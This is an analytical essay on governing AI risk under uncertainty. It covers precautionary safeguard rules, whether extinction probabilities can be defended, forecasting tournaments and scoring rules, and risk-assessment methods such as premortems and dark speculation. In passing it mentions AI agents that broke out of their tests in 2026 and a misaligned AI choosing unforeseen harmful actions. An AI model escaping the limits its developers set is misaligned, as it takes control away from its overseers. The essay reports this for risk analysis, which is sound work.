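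A "cannot rule out" rule shifts the burden of proof by requiring a company to add safeguards unless it can establish that a model is not dangerous. An ordinary if-then commitment requires them only after the company has established that the model is dangerous. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear, which is becoming the usual case for advanced models.

Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a dangerous capability. Tests identify ten of these and give an unclear result for the other ten. Of the 80 harmless models, the tests clear 50 and give an unclear result for 30. A company that adds safeguards only when tests prove danger will add them to ten models and miss the other ten dangerous ones. A company that adds safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out danger will cover all 20 dangerous models, but also 30 harmless ones. If models improve until they pass every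 easy test, the tests will clear fewer of the harmless ones, and the second rule will eventually require safeguards for almost every model.

In Astra's case, stronger evidence arrived quickly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold, after it had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have run a model with critical cyber capabilities under weaker controls for another 25 days. However, OpenAI assessed its own model, and it confirmed only that the model had the capability, not that harm would have followed under the weaker controls.

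The biological case is still unresolved. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The biology trial is a partial check on those decisions because it used models from the same period with their safety filters off. It found no clear benefit to novices, which suggests that the extra safeguards may not have been needed for them, but the intervals were wide enough to include a benefit that would have justified the safeguards. The trial did not test whether the models help trained biologists.

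Companies can also change the rules as they approach the thresholds. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had come close to a critical threshold, and the third version of Anthropic's framework replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with a single one, equivalent to the higher of the two. A rewrite may correct a rule that no longer fits the technology or relax an inconvenient one, and outsiders can't tell which from the timing alone.

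### Precaution and resilience

The "cannot rule out" rule is a form of precaution, a principle with a weak and a strong version. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The strong version forbids a new technology until its developers prove that it will do no harm. No developer could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because even a long record without accidents only puts an upper limit on the accident rate.

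Precaution can sacrifice real benefits to avoid dangers that do not exist, and the people who would have benefited rarely know it. Cybersecurity offers unusually concrete figures for these benefits. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates as Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, some of which Mozilla, its maker, had begun to fix. The model also helped produce working attacks on 588 unknown flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. If OpenAI had shelved the model, defenders would have had to find these flaws some other way, possibly after criminals did. Less drastic precautions also sacrifice some benefits. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards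 to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work.

The alternative is to accept that some harms will be unexpected and prepare to recover from them. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that ordinary risk management assumes knowledge of the possible outcomes, which nobody has for generative AI, so rules based on it cannot prevent unforeseeable harms. She maintains that some harm is inevitable while people learn to use the technology, and that governments should therefore write rules for specific uses and ensure that victims are compensated, for example through insurance.

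Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They recommend resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because this concentrates power and leaves everyone else unprepared if the technology leaks. Defences such as email filters also work against phishing no matter which model, if any, wrote the message.

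The great advantage of resilience is that it doesn't require anyone to predict the exact harm. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better prepared for an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary attack or a power failure. Bengio and colleagues also consider resilience important because they expect other safeguards to fail sometimes.

But people can learn from harm only if they survive it and can undo enough of the damage. Compensation is of little use after an engineered pandemic, and an insurer could not pay for the losses. Insurers also set prices from past losses, which don't exist for an unprecedented catastrophe. The slow spread of AI through the economy gives little protection against a single attacker, who needs only one capable model. For harms of this kind, the case for resilience depends on the first event being small enough to serve as a warning, which is not guaranteed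 when losses are heavy-tailed.

Most harms from generative AI so far have been reversible. A bad answer from a chatbot or an unfair hiring tool can do serious damage, but developers can correct the system and courts can award compensation. Precaution against every such harm would be very expensive, and learning from use has worked well for them. Decisions are harder when it is unclear whether a harm can be reversed, as with the slow loss of skills or of trust in institutions.

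Restricted releases like that of GPT-6 Cyber combine the two approaches. Defenders get time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tool, and OpenAI can withdraw access if something goes wrong, which comes close to what Collingridge recommended. This head start lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions. OpenAI had reported 304 critical Linux flaws to the system's maintainers, along with proposed repairs, but a repair protects only the computers where it is installed.

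## Whether anyone can defend a probability for an unprecedented harm

The choice between acting early and waiting for evidence depends on how likely the danger is. Published estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction range from almost zero to 20% or more, and researchers disagree about whether governments should use any of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to such forecasts as research, or to companies using them. But a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation. If it limited the release of open-weight models, for example, the affected companies could fairly ask how the probability was estimated. A forecaster could point to past cases,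 a theory or personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction through AI.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

A car insurer estimates risk from a reference class of past cases, which might be all drivers in one city or only those of a certain age with a certain car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. People have tried several reference classes for extinction through AI: the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans and whether people would lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class, so choosing one is a problem for car accidents too, though a smaller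 one.

A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know roughly how impacts become rarer as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to estimate how often larger impacts happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

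Suppose, with invented numbers, that one impact of a certain energy happens each year and that impacts become eight times rarer with every tenfold rise in energy. An impact a million times as energetic would then happen about once in 8⁶, or 262,000, years. If the true factor were seven, the answer would be 118,000 years, and if it were nine, 531,000 years. A moderate error in the theory therefore changes the estimate by only about a factor of two.

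Extrapolating from small asteroid impacts to large ones works because the same physics governs both. No comparable law connects a chatbot's false answer to the loss of control over a superhuman AI. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming it needs as much as the human brain and estimating how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than those about asteroids. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

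Forecasters without past cases or a theory can still ask people to trust their judgement because of their track record. But skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, few people would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year.

### Two forecasters and a floor of 1%

A record of past forecasts also reveals little about how well someone handles very small probabilities, because of the way scoring rules work. If a forecaster gives an event the probability q, the two most common rules are:

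- logarithmic score: ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not, where a score closer to zero is better;
- Brier score: (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, where a lower score is better.

Statisticians call both rules proper, because forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe.

| Forecast | Logarithmic score, no event | Logarithmic score, event | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event |
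|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1% | −0.01 | −4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 1 in a million | −0.000001 | −13.8 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

When a rare event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores almost as well as someone who gave it a one-in-a-million chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so F is the better forecaster. Each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

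The numbers are so large because G makes a mistake on only one event in 100, and each mistake costs very little. Under the Brier score, overstating a probability by d costs d² on average. G never overstates by more than 0.01, so the average cost across all events is only about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. Luck moves the score on a single event by about 0.3, the square root of a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at 0.1. Averaging over N forecasts shrinks the effect of luck by a factor of √N, so it falls to the size of F's advantage when

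√(0.1/N) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, which gives N ≈ 9 × 10¹¹.

Under the logarithmic score, F's average advantage is larger, about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the same calculation gives about 160 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events is too strong, because it depends on F and G forecasting different events. If both forecast the same events, their scores differ only on those with a true probability below 1%, and luck on the others cancels out. About 100,000 forecasts are then enough to detect the habit under either score. Only about 1,000 of those forecasts concern the rare events, so a test made up entirely of rare events could need only that many. More extreme overestimation would take even fewer forecasts to detect. By the rule of three, someone who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events is probably wrong if 300 of them pass without one happening.

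A test like that is feasible, but its questions would have to be about events such as bank failures, coups and volcanic eruptions. A forecaster who did well on them would still not have shown any skill at predicting extinction through AI. The lack of a reference class is therefore a bigger problem for these estimates than the insensitivity of the scores.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to err on the high side. For example, someone who finds risks of 0.01% and 10% equally plausible gets the best expected score by stating the average, about 5%. The average is also the right number for calculating an expected loss, but a minister who hears only "5%" will not learn that the forecaster finds 0.01% as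 plausible as 10%.

### Long-run estimates from the 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who underestimated short-run progress in AI, also estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the median estimates for AI.

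| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The medians hide much of the disagreement. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, the 75th percentile was only 1%.

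Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion moved neither side materially, even though participants could earn money for persuading others. They find this easier to understand if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and had little fear that events would soon embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were. The format may also have contributed. One participant doubted that comment threads suited such complex subjects and wanted to talk to the others directly.

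Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave estimates on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before, so the groups mostly disagreed about what such an AI would do.

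Because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. The fifth of superforecasters who did best at this gave a median extinction risk of 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts gave a median of 0.24%. There is little evidence on whether people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting the distant future, so these low figures offer limited reassurance. The expert figure also comes from only five people.

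Who joins such a tournament and who drops out may also affect the estimates. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Wording matters too, since asking for odds instead of percentages in a separate survey of the public lowered the typical estimate of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and are probably less sensitive to wording, but the institute had not tested this on them.

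### The case for stating a number

A decision implies something about probability even if nobody states one. A government that rejects a $1 billion safeguard against a $1 trillion disaster is acting as if the chance of the disaster were below 0.1%, unless it has other reasons for the rejection. A cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the disaster because nobody can quantify it gives the same result as one that assumes a probability of zero.

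Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid this problem by recommending policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The kind of resilience they favour can meet that standard. But the standard excludes every measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is substantial, which has the same effect on those measures as assuming the risk is close to zero. One reader of their essay asked why policies should not also have to do well if the risk is high. He added that Narayanan and Kapoor made a confident prediction themselves when they wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction.

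Opponents of a restriction can argue that those who want to impose it must justify it, and that a made-up number is a poor justification. With eight billion lives at stake, even a probability of one in a million gives an expected loss of 8,000 lives, so almost any measure can look worthwhile. This is a good argument against acting on a small probability that nobody can explain, but it does not show that the probability is small.

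The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who developed the study of superforecasters and helped to organise the tournament, argues that fewer events are truly unique than people claim. His example is Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. No country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. If these had happened in 30%, 5% and 10% of comparable cases (invented figures), the forecaster could start from a rough range of 5% to 30% and adjust it for what was special about Greece.

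Tetlock's method works less well for estimating the probability of extinction through AI, but it can help with parts of the question. For instance, the AI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 belong to a small reference class of systems that crossed boundaries their developers had set. That class may grow large enough for us to estimate how often such escapes happen. We cannot use it to estimate the probability that an escape leads to extinction, because no recorded case has come close to that.

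Giving probabilities as numbers can also reveal disagreements that words hide. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* points out that two engineers might both call a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely" when one means 5% and the other 25%. A space agency might plan differently for each. Alexander does not think that giving a probability implies any particular amount of knowledge. People give 50% for heads on a fair coin, and also on a coin they believe is biased when they don't know which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind an estimate can ask.

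Alexander adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world would have to say 50%, and that people who find this absurd must know something after all, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But the 50% depends on dividing the future into two outcomes. With three outcomes (AI destroys the world, something else does, or nothing does), the same person would assign a probability of one third to AI destroying the world. Alexander's broader point still holds, because people who reject both figures need reasons for thinking the risk is lower.

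People can misunderstand one another even when they use numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. But they could only notice this difference because she had given a number.

Any such number also depends on what people are expected to do about the danger. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if astronomers were certain to deflect a dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. An estimate of 0.38% for AI may likewise depend on the expectation that companies and governments will take precautions, in which case it is not a reason to forgo them.

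Some decisions do not require people to agree on a probability. In most of the tournament's surveys, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of extra money or researchers for reducing extinction risks, although their estimates differed by a factor of eight. In the exception, superforecasters divided an imaginary $50 billion from scratch after the tournament and gave the largest share to nuclear risk.

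### Ranges and potential surprise

A probability range, such as 0.01% to 1%, lets an analyst admit that the evidence does not support a single figure. The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed a more radical alternative in the mid-twentieth century. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, Derbyshire (2026) argues that risk analysts should adopt it. Decision-makers ask how surprised they would be by each outcome, given how they see the world today. They score the outcome from 0, if nothing seems to stand in its way, to 10, if it seems impossible.

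Probabilities of competing outcomes must add up to 100%, but surprise scores have no required total, so several incompatible outcomes can all score 0. For each option, the decision-maker then picks out the most striking gain and the most striking loss, taking both size and surprise into account, and compares these pairs.

Suppose an electricity company has handed control of its grid to AI agents and must decide whether to keep a manual control room. The room costs $30 million a year (all figures here are invented) and would prevent a $20 billion blackout of a kind that has never happened.

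With a single estimate of 0.1% a year, the expected annual loss from the blackout is $20 million. The company should therefore close the room, which pays for itself only if the probability is above 0.15%.

With a range of 0.01% to 1%, the expected loss lies between $2 million and $200 million a year. The range includes the break-even probability of 0.15%, so the evidence does not settle whether to keep the room. The company can still compare the possible mistakes. Keeping the room would waste at most $28 million a year on average, while closing it could cost $170 million a year more than it saves, so a cautious company would keep it. If the range were 0.01% to 0.1%, closing the room would be cheaper at every value. The ends of a range are also judgements, though, and a range wide enough for everyone to accept may be too wide to guide the decision.

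Using potential surprise, the directors might give the blackout a score of 4, because they can see how it could happen and know of no firm obstacle. Closing the room would then bring an unsurprising saving of $30 million a year but risk a moderately surprising loss of $20 billion. Keeping it would cost that $30 million a year but give them a chance to prevent the loss. Most directors would probably decide to keep the room, without having to invent a probability.

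Suppose an engineer later realizes that hackers could trick the agents into destroying equipment that takes a year to replace. The directors can give this danger a score of 5 without changing the blackout's score of 4. Derbyshire regards this as the method's great advantage. By contrast, an analyst who has assigned 95% to the known scenarios and 5% to "everything else" must lower the figures for the known scenarios if the new one deserves 20%. This is a problem when the scenarios are rival explanations of the same event. It matters less for rare harms, because an analyst can usually take the probability of a new one from the 99.9% chance that nothing happens.

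The company also can't tell from a potential surprise score of 4 whether the room would still be worth keeping at $300 million a year. One director may give a 4 where another gives a 7, and no scoring rule can establish who was right.

Derbyshire's main example is the British government's decision in early 2020 to model the spread of COVID-19 before imposing a strict quarantine. He thinks the government might have acted at once if it had focused on the worst case, and cites an estimate that acting a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. This example relies on hindsight, since the same focus would also have justified quarantines for outbreaks that turned out to be minor. A randomised trial by Derbyshire and others offers better evidence for part of the idea. People asked for "surprising" values gave more extreme ones than people asked for values that were extreme but still probable.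 Asking about surprise could therefore help analysts think of worse cases, even if they then use probabilities or ranges to decide how much to spend.

### Harms that happen often enough to check

Most harms from generative AI happen often enough that people can correct a bad estimate by comparing it with what happens. A bank that expects fraud in one of every 500 payments approved by its AI can check that estimate against a month of payments. Estimates for rarer harms take longer to check. Suppose forecasters give each of ten countries a 10% chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that cuts off power to a million people. If the risks are independent, the chance of no such attack in five years is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so five years without one would be strong evidence that the forecasters' estimate was too high.

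Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones for this reason, but warn that a question can have an easily checked answer and still mean little. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question defined parity by results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They did not think good exam results would even show whether AI could replace workers.

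Waiting will do little to settle the dispute over extinction, because the experts and the superforecasters both thought AI very unlikely to cause it by 2050. If humanity reaches 2050 without an AI extinction, someone who now finds the two groups' medians equally credible should lower their confidence in the experts' figure only from 50% to 49.7%.

Researchers have therefore looked for nearer events that would change people's long-run estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, and would raise that to 15% if a certain event happened and lower it to 2% if it didn't, has implicitly given the event a 23% chance, which others can check. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions about such events. Good questions may be hard to find, because the tournament's most and least worried participants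 largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators.

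## Methods for analysing harms without precedent

People can search methodically for unprecedented harms even when they cannot agree on how probable those harms are. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that AI companies could adopt. They expected no single technique to be sufficient and advised companies to combine several. Analysts need to find scenarios they would otherwise miss, and then avoid overrating them.

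### Asking "what if?"

The structured what-if technique is a simple way to look for hazards that began in the chemical industry and later spread to hospitals. A facilitator brings together people who know a system, and they agree on its purpose and boundaries. The facilitator reads out prompts such as "wrong person" or "wrong amount", which the team turns into questions. For each plausible problem, they record the causes, consequences and existing safeguards, judge how serious the risk is, and decide whether to do more.

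The table applies seven typical prompts to an invented pharmacy chatbot that tells customers when their prescriptions are ready, answers simple questions about medicines and orders repeat prescriptions.

| Prompt | What if... | Possible harm | Safeguard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | a teenager asks about a parent's prescription? | Loss of privacy | Identity check before showing records |
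| Wrong information | the chatbot invents an answer about mixing two medicines? | Poisoning | Answers only from approved leaflets |
| Wrong amount | it gives a child's parent the adult dose? | Overdose | Pharmacist answers all dosing questions |
| Wrong time | it says a medicine is ready a day early? | Missed dose | Live link to the stock system |
| Wrong place | a tourist asks about a medicine sold under another name at home? | Wrong ingredient | Question about the name on the packet |
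| Failed control | the emergency filter misses "I took the whole box"? | Delayed treatment | Tests with slang and misspellings |
| Failed equipment | the service goes down over a holiday weekend? | Patients run out of medicine | Telephone line with staff |

The prompts work here because the pharmacy has decided what the chatbot is for, so the team can recognise a wrong dose or a wrong customer. The company that built the underlying language model has no such defined use against which to judge errors. Ziosi and colleagues note that NIST, the American standards institute, asks organisations to specify why they are developing a system, whom it will affect and in what setting. NIST also offers separate profiles for sectors such as finance and healthcare.

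Applying seven prompts to each of three functions gives the pharmacy 21 questions, which would take less than an hour at two minutes each. If the model's developer covered 200 uses and ten groups of users, the same prompts would give 14,000 questions and take more than 460 hours. Sector profiles would divide up the work, but some uses don't belong to any sector.

The prompts also cover departures from the designers' intentions. A lonely customer who talks to the pharmacy's chatbot every night fits none of the seven prompts, because nothing has malfunctioned. Early lists of harms from generative AI also left out this kind of case.

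A 2014 study by Henry Potts and colleagues gives some idea of how much such searches miss. At a clinic for patients taking blood thinners, they held a what-if workshop and one using another standard method, failure modes and effects analysis. Participants identified 61 risks in the what-if workshop and 72 in the other, but fewer than half of the risks from either workshop also came up in the other. There was also little overlap with the risks found through staff interviews and investigations of past incidents.

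Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches by multiplying their sizes and dividing by the number of fish caught both times. The workshops had at most 30 risks in common, so the same method gives at least

61 × 72 ÷ 30 ≈ 146 risks,

of which the two workshops together found about 103. The estimate assumes that the workshops searched independently, which is doubtful for two sessions held at the same clinic on the same day. Still, it supports Koessler and Schuett's advice to use several methods.

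### Starting from what a system can do

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers trace how smaller failures could combine into an accident and calculate how likely each combination is, as in the FAA's example of two failing components. This is difficult for AI, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), because nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, and an AI system may develop new ways of failing while it is running. The paper compares such a system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic during operation.

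Their version starts from what a system can do, so it depends less on the system having a fixed purpose. Assessors collect test results, specifications and expert opinions. They then go through the system's aspects, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (the actions its tools and access allow). They trace how these aspects could lead to harms, and also work backward from harms to the aspects that could contribute to them. Finally, they place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, each spanning a factor of ten, for example, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

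Working backward from a harm could reveal a danger in the pharmacy's chatbot that the what-if table missed. An assessor who started from a national insulin shortage might notice that the chatbot can place orders. If a false rumour of a shortage spread, the chatbot might advise thousands of customers to reorder early, and their orders could cause a real shortage.

If the assessors divide this pathway into three steps and give each a probability between 1% and 10%, multiplying them gives a range from one in a million to one in a thousand, a factor of 1,000. But the errors may partly cancel. If they are independent, and each probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of results spans a factor of only about 46.

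The bands show the uncertainty, but assessors still have to choose them, and the dispute over whether anyone can justify such probabilities applies to bands too. Support theory also suggests that describing more pathways will raise the total estimate even if the system has not become more dangerous.

The original method has a long record in nuclear power. In 1975, Norman Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study for the American nuclear regulator estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later, a review panel concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Three major accidents worldwide have destroyed five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because the study examined only two American reactors.

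Rasmussen's team did better at identifying what could go wrong. They had singled out small leaks and operator errors as important sources of risk, and both contributed to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The pathways in an AI assessment may likewise be more useful than the numbers. But Rasmussen's team had data on how often pumps and valves failed, and AI assessors have nothing comparable for most steps in their pathways.

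### Imagining that the failure has already happened

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed. Each member spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. The members then take turns reading out their reasons, and the team uses them to improve the plan. The pharmacy's staff, for example, might imagine that it is next October and the company has had to withdraw the chatbot. People who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's project can speak more freely when they have been asked to find fault.

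The premortem builds on experiments that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in *Back to the Future* (1989). People gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when the researchers presented it as certain rather than uncertain. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered much less.

The 1989 experiments on imagining that an event has already occurred measured how many reasons people gave and what kind, not whether the reasons were correct. They therefore do not establish Klein's 2007 claim that this exercise makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

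Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem with 178 people who evaluated a plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its strengths and weaknesses, or only its weaknesses. Lowering confidence is useful if people are usually overconfident about their plans, but the experiment did not test whether the participants had found the plan's real faults.

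A premortem can help people mention problems they already half suspect. It probably helps less with an unprecedented harm, because the team still has to imagine the failure using familiar ideas, as Ward's students did with their imaginary animals.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In a study John Carroll published in 1978, people who were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election tended to expect the result they had imagined. A team that has just pictured its chatbot failing is therefore poorly placed to estimate how likely that failure is.

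### Why detail makes a story convincing

Detailed scenarios are hard to judge because of the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper, forecasters made this error when judging the chance of a diplomatic break combined with an invasion of Poland. In another test from the paper, one group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The typical estimates were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by the earthquake, although the first event includes the second.

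The earthquake makes the flood easier to believe because it supplies a cause. But the probability of a scenario falls quickly as the scenario gets longer. If it has five steps, each with a 50% chance given the steps before it, the whole scenario has only about a 3% chance.

To estimate the losses from a bomb, an insurer needs a scenario that specifies the street corner and the wind direction, but those details may also make the attack seem more likely.

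Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the narrower group. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only about 25% made this mistake. Counts may help less with unprecedented harms, because 100 possible versions of next year are much harder to picture than 100 men.

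### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose a process called dark speculation, in which one group writes scenarios and another judges them. The process is meant to identify previously unimagined catastrophes, then estimate their risk alongside that of catastrophes already observed.

In each round, an agency writes a detailed scenario that specifies the people, the AI systems and the order of events. The agency could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit organisation. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimate how likely the scenario is over a given period and how much damage it would do. They also update their estimates for past catastrophes. The agency combines all the estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and starts another round.

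In one of Carpenter and colleagues' scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and spreads it on New York subway trains. The trains carry 5,000 people before the authorities close the subway. The most useful scenarios include a turning point at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In the subway case, monitoring for suspicious requests to the AI system could have alerted the security services. Finding such a point can be valuable even if nobody trusts the estimate of the scenario's probability.

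The combined estimate of the yearly loss is the sum of λ × ξ over all observed and imagined types of catastrophe, where λ is how often a type occurs per year and ξ is its average loss. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history but has a probability π of noticing each imagined risk anyway. On average, that analyst's estimate differs from the combined one by

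(π − 1) × (λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + …),

where the sum covers only the imagined types. The difference is negative whenever π is below 1. The table gives an example with invented figures.

| Type of event | Frequency | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: large fraud with a cloned voice | Twice a year | $50 million | $100 million |
| Imagined: attack on a city's water supply | Once in 50 years | $2 billion | $40 million |
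| Imagined: nationwide failure of hospital computers | Once in 100 years | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Imagined: engineered epidemic | Once in 1,000 years | $100 billion | $100 million |

The combined estimate is $340 million a year, compared with $100 million from history alone. An analyst with a 25% chance of noticing each imagined risk would estimate $160 million on average. Losses also appear to vary much less than they do when the estimate uses only history. If every event of a type causes the same loss, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about $71 million for the frauds alone and $3.3 billion for all four types.

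### Where dark speculation could go wrong

The comparison favours speculation partly because of its assumptions. Carpenter and colleagues measure the history-only analyst's error against the combined estimate rather than the true risk. They also assume that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero.

Overestimating the expected loss from imagined events by more than a factor of two is a bigger error than ignoring those events. If the true expected loss is T, an analyst who ignores the events is wrong by T. If the underwriters overestimate the loss as c × T, they are wrong by (c − 1) × T, which is larger than T if c is above 2. A planner might still prefer to overestimate, because missing a catastrophe can be worse than preparing for one that does not come. But estimating the loss to within a factor of two is hard when superforecasters and AI experts differed by a factor of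 eight on the risk of extinction.

Detailed scenarios could easily lead underwriters to greatly overestimate a risk. The chance of a bomb exploding at one particular street corner at 11 a.m. is almost zero, so underwriters have to estimate the frequency of a broader type of attack. Suppose that this type occurs once in 100 years, and that nine attacks out of ten cost $1 billion and the tenth costs $10 billion. The average loss is then $1.9 billion, or $19 million a year. If the scenario describes the worst attack and the underwriters multiply its loss by the frequency of the whole type, they will get $100 million a year, more than five times too much. They could also count the same risk twice if two scenarios describe attacks of the same type.

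Separating writers from underwriters guards against some exaggeration. A writer may become attached to a frightening story, but an experienced underwriter can still give it a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues show that the separation works if underwriters correct their estimates enough as the imagined disaster grows. An exaggerated estimate also distorts the average less as the number of rounds grows.

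However, the added detail misled the forecasters in the Poland test even though they had not written the story they judged. It might be better to give the full scenario only to the people who estimate the losses, and a short description of the type of event to those who estimate its frequency.

No one has yet tested the whole process. In the American terrorism exercise that inspired it, insurers mainly provide loss figures, so the exercise offers little evidence that underwriters can estimate how often such attacks would happen. Carpenter and colleagues present a mathematical model and suggest trying the process to see whether it is useful.

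They also acknowledge several weaknesses in the model. It treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack may inspire others, and damage to a power grid can spread to transport and finance. Scenario writers may stay close to events they already know, and a misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions that people had not imagined. Some scenarios may also have to stay secret, because publishing them could teach attackers.

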